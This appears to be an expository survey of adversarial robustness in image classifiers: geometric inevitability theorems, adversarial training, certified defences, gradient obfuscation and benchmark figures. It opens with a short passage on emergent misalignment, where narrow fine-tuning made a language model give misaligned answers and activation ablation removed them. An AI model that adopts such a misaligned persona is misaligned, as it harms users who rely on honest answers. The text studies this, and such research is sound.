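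Experiments on a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass on while processing text, give some evidence about how narrow training affects answers to unrelated prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a model that gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time after narrow fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning while removing a small set of directions from the activations, the rate fell to 0%. Removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%, so the choice of directions mattered. Removing the chosen directions also made the answers more coherent, so the model did not appear safer just because it was producing nonsense. Adding those directions to the original model's activations, without any fine-tuning, also produced broad misalignment.

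This suggests that unrelated prompts can depend on the same internal directions, so training on one topic changes answers on another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further signs of this when narrow fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test prompts in partly similar ways. The misalignment varied across test questions, and the activations before fine-tuning could be used to predict which questions it would affect most.

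Local elasticity could fit these results if similarity depends on what happens inside the model rather than on the topic of the prompt. Researchers could use the kernel to test this by computing the parameter gradients for the bad answers in the training data and for harmful answers to unrelated questions, then checking whether their inner products predict which answers become more likely. They would have to repeat the measurement during training, because the kernel changes as the model learns.

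## Whether every classifier must have adversarial examples

Most explanations attribute adversarial examples to something a network has learned or failed to learn, which suggests that better training could remove them. Some researchers have argued instead that the geometry of high-dimensional spaces makes them unavoidable. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates two versions of this argument. One applies only to classifiers that make some mistakes on ordinary inputs, and the other applies to every classifier, however accurate.

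### Concentration of measure

Both versions rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that isn't extremely small.

On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a randomly chosen point typically has a size of about 1/√n. In three dimensions this is 0.58, and points spread widely between the poles. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture it is only 0.018, so nearly all points lie very close to the equator, wherever we put the poles.

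In three dimensions, a hemisphere together with every point within a distance of 0.1 of it covers 55% of the sphere. In 3,072 dimensions, the same enlargement leaves out fewer than one point in 7 million. A theorem called an isoperimetric inequality shows that, of all the sets that cover half the sphere, the hemisphere has the fewest points within any given distance of it, so sets of other shapes grow at least as much. Even a set that covers only 1% of the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, whatever its shape, is on average within about 0.04 of a random point.

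If that 1% consists of the points a classifier gets wrong, almost every correctly classified point has an error close by.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on an artificial task where the right answer is always known. Each point lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which one. After training on 50 million points, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units made no errors on 20 million new ones.

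The researchers attacked the network with PGD, but moved the point back onto its sphere after every step so that the correct answer couldn't change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points there were 1.25 apart. These errors lie on the data manifold, so directions in which the data never vary can't explain them. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

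Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit that holds for any classifier on this task. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal random number stays below with probability q, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. At one in 10 million, the limit is only 0.23, so errors at a distance of 0.18 are unsurprising. The researchers trained 60 networks with three architectures and various amounts of data. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the limit.

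The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and this task has a simple one, which checks whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) made this objection in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* and concluded that the difficulty comes from the particular networks used. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

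Gilmer and colleagues also found a network that could solve the task perfectly. Its units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. When the network was trained on 50 million points, the ellipsoid lay entirely between the spheres. When it was trained on only 1 million, it misclassified none of 20 million random points, but the ellipsoid fell outside the gap between the spheres along more than 300 of its 500 axes. For a typical point, the boundary's errors along different axes cancel, but an attacker can move the point along axes where they don't.

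When the researchers started with a perfect version of this network and kept training it, adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps. Training can lower the average loss while making the worst cases worse. On this task, then, the errors come from training, and geometry explains why these rare errors lie near almost every point.

### Errors in noise and the distance to the boundary

Real networks make few errors on clean pictures but more on noisy ones. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) used the error rate on noisy pictures to predict how far a picture is from the decision boundary.

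Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance d from a picture. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value also has a standard deviation of σ in the direction of the boundary, however many dimensions there are. The noisy picture crosses the boundary when this one component exceeds d. If that happens in a share μ of cases, then

d = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise, σ√n, does grow with the number of dimensions n. In three dimensions the noise is about 0.17 long, so an error 0.23 away would not seem close. In 3,072 dimensions it is about 5.5 long, or 24 times the distance to the boundary.

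Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For most pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the relationship was close to what a flat boundary would produce. The adversarially trained network deviated most from this prediction, because its boundary was farther away than its errors in noise suggested.

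The formula can still overestimate the distance to the nearest error. Noise with σ = 0.08 caused a photograph of a panda to be classified as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, so the formula predicts a boundary at a distance of 0.246. An attack targeting that label succeeded at 0.189, but an attack that allowed any wrong label produced "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

A second result needs no assumption about the boundary's shape. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the copies of a picture with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. The typical distance reaches this limit when the boundary is flat. The result applies to the noisy copies and does not guarantee an error near the clean original. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception to the general pattern, because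 it resisted small perturbations better but made no fewer errors in noise.

Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are about as close to the original pictures as we should expect from networks' error rates on noisy pictures. This does not explain why networks make those errors, and training on noise did not settle the question. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise up to σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training pictures but only 77.5% on noisy test pictures.

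### Theorems about every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that also covers classifiers with perfect accuracy. They treat the n values of a picture as a point in a cube with sides of length 1. Each class has a probability density over the cube, which measures how tightly its pictures crowd together. The theorem makes two assumptions:

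- The density of the class never exceeds some number U. If the pictures spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1, and the more they crowd together, the larger it is.
- The classifier gives that class's label to no more than half of the cube.

A random picture of the class is then either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

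With U = 1 and ε = 1, this probability is over 99% in any number of dimensions. The cube's diagonal is √n long, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10, so a perturbation of length 1 is tiny by comparison.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, started from a different assumption. They suppose that a smooth function, the generator, turns d independent, normally distributed random numbers into a picture. Smooth means that small changes in those numbers make only small changes in the picture, enlarging distances by a factor of at most L. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, the share of them that have a differently labelled picture within a distance η is at least

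1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²))

For η = 2L this is 83%. If L is 1 and the pictures are typically as long as the lists of random numbers, about √d, then 2L is 20% of a picture's length when d is 100 and 2% when d is 10,000. The theorem may also explain transfer, because two classifiers that disagree on few pictures must share many of the perturbations that change their labels.

To compare the theorem with real networks, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and another on photographs of house numbers. The next table shows how large a perturbation, as a share of a typical picture's length, is enough to change the label of a quarter of the pictures. One column allows only perturbations that turn a picture into another one the generator can produce.

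| Pictures and networks | Theoretical maximum | Measured, generated pictures only | Measured, any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, three ordinary networks | 36% | 3.1% to 3.3% | 0.39% to 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, two ordinary networks | 10% | 0.48% to 0.59% | 0.020% to 0.023% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks fail at perturbations more than 400 times smaller than the maximum the theorem allows. Even the adversarially trained network fails at perturbations 50 times smaller. The maximum may be too high, because it depends on a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness, but as it stands it can't explain why imperceptible changes are enough to change a network's output.

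The last two columns differ by a factor of more than 20 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, and Fawzi and colleagues proved that this gap is avoidable in principle. A classifier could give any altered picture the label of the closest picture the generator can produce. It would then withstand arbitrary changes at least half as large as those it withstands among generated pictures. But finding the closest generated picture may be slow, and the method requires an accurate generator.

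### Robust classifiers that are too costly to find

A robust classifier may exist without any practical way to learn it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn distinguish four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

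"Adversarial examples from computational constraints" gives evidence against the explanation that robust classifiers exist but take too much data to learn. If a robust classifier exists among N candidates, the number of training examples needed to find one nearly as good grows only with the logarithm of N. An algorithm can test every candidate on the data and discard the bad ones, although this might take exponential time. Schmidt and colleagues had earlier found a task in which robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning, but only by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of input values.

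In support of the third reason, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task with two classes that look almost identical except along a few hidden directions, where they differ widely. A classifier that used those directions could tolerate large perturbations, but the averages an algorithm might use to find them closely match those of Gaussian noise. An efficient algorithm can still learn a linear boundary that separates the classes, though the resulting classifier is fragile.

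Their proof covers algorithms that learn from averages over the data, including gradient descent. Any such algorithm needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with the dimension to become robust to even small perturbations. The proof doesn't cover algorithms that use individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, though the researchers believe the task is hard for those too. It shows that computational limits can prevent an algorithm from learning a robust classifier, but doesn't establish that they do so for photographs, where the robust patterns aren't obviously hidden in this way.

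### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a limit on smoothness that depends on the size of the network. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the output per unit of change in the input. If the constant is small, a small perturbation can't change the output much.

Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples that have d input values each. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely it fits them, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

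√(nd/p)

Fitting n examples generally takes only about n parameters, which makes this bound √d. To keep the constant from growing with the number of input values, the network needs about nd parameters. The law assumes that the inputs come from a distribution with concentration of measure, or from a mixture of such distributions. It also assumes that the labels are partly random, that the network's error on the training examples is lower than this randomness alone would cause, and that no parameter is enormous.

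The proof first bounds the probability that one fixed function fits random labels of 1 and −1. By concentration of measure, a function with Lipschitz constant L has nearly the same value at almost all inputs, so it rarely gets both labels right. The probability that it fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For a reasonable chance that at least one of them fits the data, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

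Under the law, a network that fits the random part of the labels must be large to be smooth, though size does not guarantee smoothness. The law allows a small network to be smooth if training stops before the network fits that random part.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with results from robust networks for MNIST, in what they call a highly speculative calculation. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures, and they guessed that the digits effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, so under the law a smooth network would need roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million.

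For ImageNet, they estimated that robustness would require 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robust networks at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. The estimate assumes thousands of effective dimensions, but they also cite a measurement of about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters. Some of those networks were already that large, so we can't determine from this calculation whether robust ImageNet networks were too small.

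*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to data that don't show concentration of measure. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers further cases, such as networks with several outputs and training examples that depend on one another, and gives explicit constants for the original theorem. These constants divide √(nd/p) by at least 512. For 60,000 Gaussian inputs of 784 values each and a typical length of 1, the theorem guarantees a Lipschitz constant above 1 only for networks with fewer than about 200 parameters. The law may correctly describe how smoothness changes with network size, but the proven version puts no useful limit on real networks.

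### Natural pictures and the theorems' assumptions

The error rate on ordinary pictures doesn't fully explain how fragile real networks are. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits, with an average distance of 6.59 from a digit to the set. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. A network could therefore be about five times as robust without making fewer mistakes on clean digits.

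The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues covers accurate classifiers, but it depends on the number U, which can be enormous for natural pictures. If a class of CIFAR-10 pictures used only half the range of each of the 3,072 values, it would fill about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of the cube, so U would be at least 10⁹²⁵. The theorem would then guarantee nothing for perturbations shorter than about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two pictures of random static, about 23. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows a length of only 1.7. Natural classes are probably much more concentrated than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

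Like Tanay and Griffin, Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits. They replaced each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the picture's length. But ordinary networks were easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which the researchers attribute to weaknesses in training. With adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool the networks grew with the picture, as predicted. CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool than networks for enlarged digits with about the same number of pixels, so the researchers think the complexity of the pictures matters more than the number of dimensions. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

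In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) used the same natural pictures at several resolutions and found that the share of the input space a class occupies shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. This conflicts with the assumptions behind most proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable. It also meets a condition that Pal and colleagues had proved necessary for a robust classifier, although the classes must also be well separated.

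Attacks still became easier at higher resolutions, for both ordinary networks and ones designed to be more robust. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly larger perturbations than causing any error, and the difference shrank as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this comes from geometry combined with the data or from the networks' architecture. Since the theorems' assumptions fail on these images, the trend can't confirm the theorems.

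A simpler objection to arguments from concentration is that natural pictures might not be typical points. These arguments show that most points of a high-dimensional region lie near its edge. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that if natural pictures all lay near the centre, the argument would not explain why small changes can alter their labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that concentration on a sphere is probably not enough to explain adversarial examples in practice.

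Other recent work makes assumptions about the network instead. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks with random weights. This suggests that architecture can make a network fragile before any training, but the proof doesn't cover trained networks, so training might still remove the fragility.

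Human vision is the most direct evidence that much better robustness is possible. Salvatore and colleagues note that after more than a decade of work, networks are still nowhere near as robust as people, or at least that the perturbations that fool networks don't fool people. The second claim is weaker, because those perturbations are computed from a network's gradients, and nobody can compute the gradients of a person's visual system. Some small perturbations can influence people's answers. But if people do resist small changes, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues implies that natural pictures can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. In that case, the theorem wouldn't rule out a robust classifier for photographs.

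## Why robustness shown in one place does not carry over to another

Researchers have made progress towards robust classifiers, but each result holds only under certain conditions. A network that resists perturbations of one size may fail at a larger one, and a proof that it is robust around one picture doesn't apply to other pictures.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the average loss low even after an attacker has altered every training picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as a min-max problem:

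min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

θ stands for the parameters of the network f, x is a training picture with label y, and L is the loss. S is the set of allowed perturbations, usually those with an L∞ norm of at most 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The attacker solves the inner maximization over S, while the trainer solves the outer minimization over θ.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with PGD, typically using ten steps per picture. Each training iteration then takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

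Robustness on training pictures carries over to new pictures less well than ordinary accuracy does. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that after a certain point in training, the error on attacked training pictures keeps falling while the error on attacked test pictures rises. More training data improves robustness on new pictures. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists two CIFAR-10 networks that come from one paper and have the same architecture. The one trained only on the standard pictures has a robust accuracy of 57.14%, and the one trained with additional pictures has 65.87%.

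The set S also limits the protection. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-34 networks with an L∞ budget of 8/255, then attacked them with other budgets and another norm. The table gives the success rate of the strongest of their four attacks.

| Allowed perturbation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ norm of 4/255 | 33.2% | 62.9% |
| L∞ norm of 8/255 (as in training) | 58.8% | 80.6% |
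| L∞ norm of 12/255 | 80.2% | 91.5% |
| L∞ norm of 16/255 | 92.9% | 96.4% |
| L2 norm of 0.5 | 38.2% | 64.3% |
| L2 norm of 1 | 72.6% | 84.5% |
| L2 norm of 2 | 98.9% | 98.7% |

The protection fades gradually as the L∞ budget grows, and little is left at twice the training budget. The network trained on perturbations that change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, which gives an L2 norm of 1.74. Yet perturbations with an L2 norm of only 1 fooled it more often than those within its training budget. A perturbation with a small L2 norm can still change a few pixels by far more than 8/255, which never happened during training.

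An attacker who can choose the type of perturbation does even better. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case over all the attacks, accuracy was worse than random guessing.

### A guarantee for one input

Some methods prove robustness instead of searching for attacks. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established for the L2 norm, turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To label a picture x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common label.

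Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up, B. The label that g gives to x can't change under any perturbation with an L2 norm below the certified radius

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

As before, Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a value of the standard normal distribution, and Φ does the reverse.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among regions that contain a share p_A of the cloud, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. So A's share can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and by the same argument B's can't rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two bounds are equal when ‖δ‖ = R.

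Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(p_A) ≈ 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) ≈ −2.33, so R ≈ 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16. At that distance, the two labels could each have a 50% share.

The guarantee covers g at this one picture, but not f, which may have an adversarial example much closer to x. Another picture has its own p_A and p_B, and if f gives many different labels to noisy copies of that picture, the radius there may be close to zero. The proof also doesn't show that A is the correct label.

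The guarantee also doesn't carry over well to other norms. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 1.16 covers L∞ perturbations only up to about 5/255, short of the usual budget of 8/255, which allows an L2 length of 1.74. For a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, the same radius covers L∞ perturbations only up to 0.8/255, less than one grey level.

Testers have to estimate p_A from samples, which limits the radius they can prove. If f labels all of 1,000 noisy copies A, a tester can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, all labelled A, the radius is about 1.9. A larger σ would also give a larger radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but f usually misclassifies more copies as the noise grows, and a σ of 0.5 is already half the range from dark to bright.

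Other methods prove robustness in the L∞ norm. RobustBench includes a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. The strongest attacks leave it with 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, less than half that of an ordinary network.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

Most robust networks have not been proven robust. The evidence for their robustness is that attacks on them failed, but an attack can miss an adversarial example close to the input because it searched poorly.

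Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the network uses it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the input gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction in which to change the input. The network is still fragile, since moving a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. An attacker can find such changes by computing the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

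Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this trick and others in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR that year and found that seven relied on hiding or distorting the gradient. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes how testing changed afterwards. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist that told testers to adapt their attacks to the defence, use several different kinds, and verify that each search had converged. In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings:

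- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss
- the same method aimed at particular wrong labels, with a loss based on differences between logits
- an attack that looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary
- a random search that uses no gradients, so hiding them doesn't stop it

Fixed settings make results from different teams comparable, but they also prevent AutoAttack from adapting to each defence. RobustBench therefore also records the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. The next table shows this for two defences that add a component to an existing robust network. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal features, and the neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation.

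| Added defence | Existing network alone | With defence, AutoAttack | With defence, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

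The added component made all four networks more robust to AutoAttack but slightly less robust to attacks adapted to the defence.

Even when the gradient is intact, an attack may target the wrong quantity. PGD raises the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct label. Liu and colleagues give an example in which one perturbation lowered that probability to 30.25%, but the label stayed the same because the most probable wrong label had only 20.24%. Another perturbation of the same picture left the correct label at 34.74% but raised the most probable wrong label to 57.45%, which changed the output. The first perturbation had the higher loss, 1.20 compared with 1.06, even though it didn't change the label.

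Their own attack therefore also raises the probability of the most likely wrong class. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded against plain adversarial training 58.79% of the time, compared with 56.55% for PGD. Against LOAT, a newer variant of adversarial training, it succeeded 51.04% of the time, compared with 45.10% for PGD. LOAT's advantage over plain adversarial training fell from 11.5 to 7.8 percentage points, so about a third of the improvement measured with PGD came from PGD being a weaker test.

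Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of constant pixels, and trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on them. Attacks that could change every pixel reduced its accuracy to 0%. When the researchers reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack, accuracy under AutoAttack was 86.25%, which would be well above the best figure on RobustBench.

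The attacker in this test didn't know about the reset and put most of the perturbation into pixels that the reset then restored. An attacker who knew about it would alter only the original pixels. Even a simpler ten-step attack reduced the network's accuracy to 60.02%, so 86.25% can't be its robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues present the reset as a way to find where the network is fragile and don't claim it is an unbeatable defence. It showed that the network is fragile in the inserted pixels, which fits the account of directions that training leaves undetermined, since those pixels never vary in the training data.

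### The best robust accuracies so far

The table below gives the highest robust accuracies on record for four common tests. The CIFAR-10 figures for the L∞ budget come from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026. The figures for ImageNet and for the L2 budget come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compiled them from the same leaderboard.

| Pictures | Budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Year of the network |
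|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% (AutoAttack only) | 95.51% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 2023 |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 62.12% (AutoAttack only) | 78.80% | 2024 |

For comparison, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

The ImageNet figure may be too high or too low. It belongs to a network with MeanSparse, whose scores on the other datasets fell by 2 to 3 points under adapted attacks. But *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a network that beat the previous L∞ record on ImageNet by 11.4 points, which probably puts it above 62%. That network was trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of over a billion captioned pictures. The leaderboard also has no networks from after 2024, so newer work may have improved on all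 of these numbers.

The CIFAR-10 record comes from the 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, who wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would be enough to solve the problem. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The other quantities come from the fit, and B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic pictures resemble real ones. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains.

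When converted to accuracy, the formula predicts that robust accuracy rises slowly and levels off near 90%. Reaching the human level, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extrapolates to almost a billion times as much computation. It also applies only to the training method they used. They concluded that progress would need better algorithms and architectures as well as scale.

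### What robustness costs and what it buys

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel calculated how far clean accuracy fell below that of an ordinary network for 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. The next table shows the average shortfall in percentage points.

| Pictures and budget | Shortfall from the best ordinary network | Shortfall from a similar or identical architecture | Identical architectures only |
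|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The first column overstates how much adversarial training reduces performance, because the best ordinary networks often have better architectures and more training data. The last column gives the fairest comparison, although the training procedures still differ in other ways.

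Non-robust features would explain at least part of the loss of accuracy, because a network that can't rely on brittle patterns has less information about the label, as in the earlier example with two values.

How much clean accuracy a network loses by being made robust varies a lot. One robust ImageNet network had a clean accuracy 0.39 points higher than the ordinary version of its architecture. Combining networks can also reduce this loss. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of an ordinary and a robust network, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

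Whether the remaining loss is acceptable depends on the use. Bunzel compares it to an insurance premium and suggests that a loss of 2 points might be acceptable, while a loss of 10 would make a network unusable.

Partial robustness helps most when the attacker has few attempts and has to keep the changes small. Against a network with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, an attacker who has to alter one particular CIFAR-10 picture by at most 8/255 will fail about three times in four, whereas the attack almost always works against an ordinary network. But an attacker who needs to succeed on only one of ten random pictures would do so about 95% of the time. The attacker may also exceed the 8/255 limit, though people or other software can notice a larger change more easily.

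### When the right answer changes

A network's answer should sometimes change, because a perturbation can change what a picture shows. In a series of pictures where a handwritten 3 gradually turns into an 8, people might start to see an 8 at a distance of 2 from the original. A fragile network that switches to "8" at a distance of 0.5 is wrong about every picture between 0.5 and 2. A network that keeps answering "3" up to a distance of 3 is right about all of those, but wrong about the pictures between 2 and 3.

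A robustness test with a budget of 3 would count all of the second network's answers as correct, because such tests compare each answer with the original picture's label. Training a network to pass this test would teach it to ignore the difference between the digits 3 and 8.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues changed pictures slightly so that people gave them a different label, but adversarially trained and even provably robust networks kept the old one. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks worse at classifying these pictures.

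A network trained to resist small changes can keep the same answer even when a change to the picture alters the right one. "Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations" traces this problem to features that predict the label in a dataset but stay the same under changes large enough to alter the label. A network can rely on such features without making mistakes on natural pictures, and adversarial training favours them. A certified radius has the same weakness. It guarantees that the network gives the same output for every input within the radius, so if the right answer changes within it, the network must get some of those inputs wrong.

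A fixed budget makes this hard to avoid, because some pictures need a much smaller change than others before they show something different. Bartoldson and colleagues found signs of this even at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. In a small study, they showed people pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and estimated that about 10% no longer fitted their original labels, including a picture of a horse in which people no longer saw a horse.

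Adversarial examples made by attacking robust networks seem to fool people more easily, according to a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues that Bartoldson and colleagues cite. If about 10% of the altered pictures no longer fit their labels, a network with human judgement would score only about 90% on the benchmark. The best network would then fall about 16 percentage points short of that score, rather than 26 short of a perfect one. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that attacks should produce only pictures that still fit their labels, but that requires a reliable way to tell when a label no longer fits.

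### Agreement with people away from natural pictures

Adversarial training directly constrains a network's answers only on natural pictures and on versions of them changed by no more than the budget. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust ImageNet classifiers agree with people on pictures outside that range in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

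Researchers took two robust classifiers and two classes, such as "lion" and "race car". An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, until it produced a picture that one classifier labelled "lion" and the other "race car", both with high probability. The researchers made 1,008 such pictures with four classifiers, all trained with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Each picture was judged by ten of the 60 participants, who chose between the two labels.

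Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. Guessing would give 50%. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' agreement with people stayed near 50% even on pictures where all ten people gave the same answer.

The design guarantees an average agreement of 50%, because the two classifiers always give opposite answers and every human choice agrees with exactly one of them. But one of the four classifiers could still have done better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier reached about 86% agreement. It is therefore informative that none of the four stood out in this way with real people.

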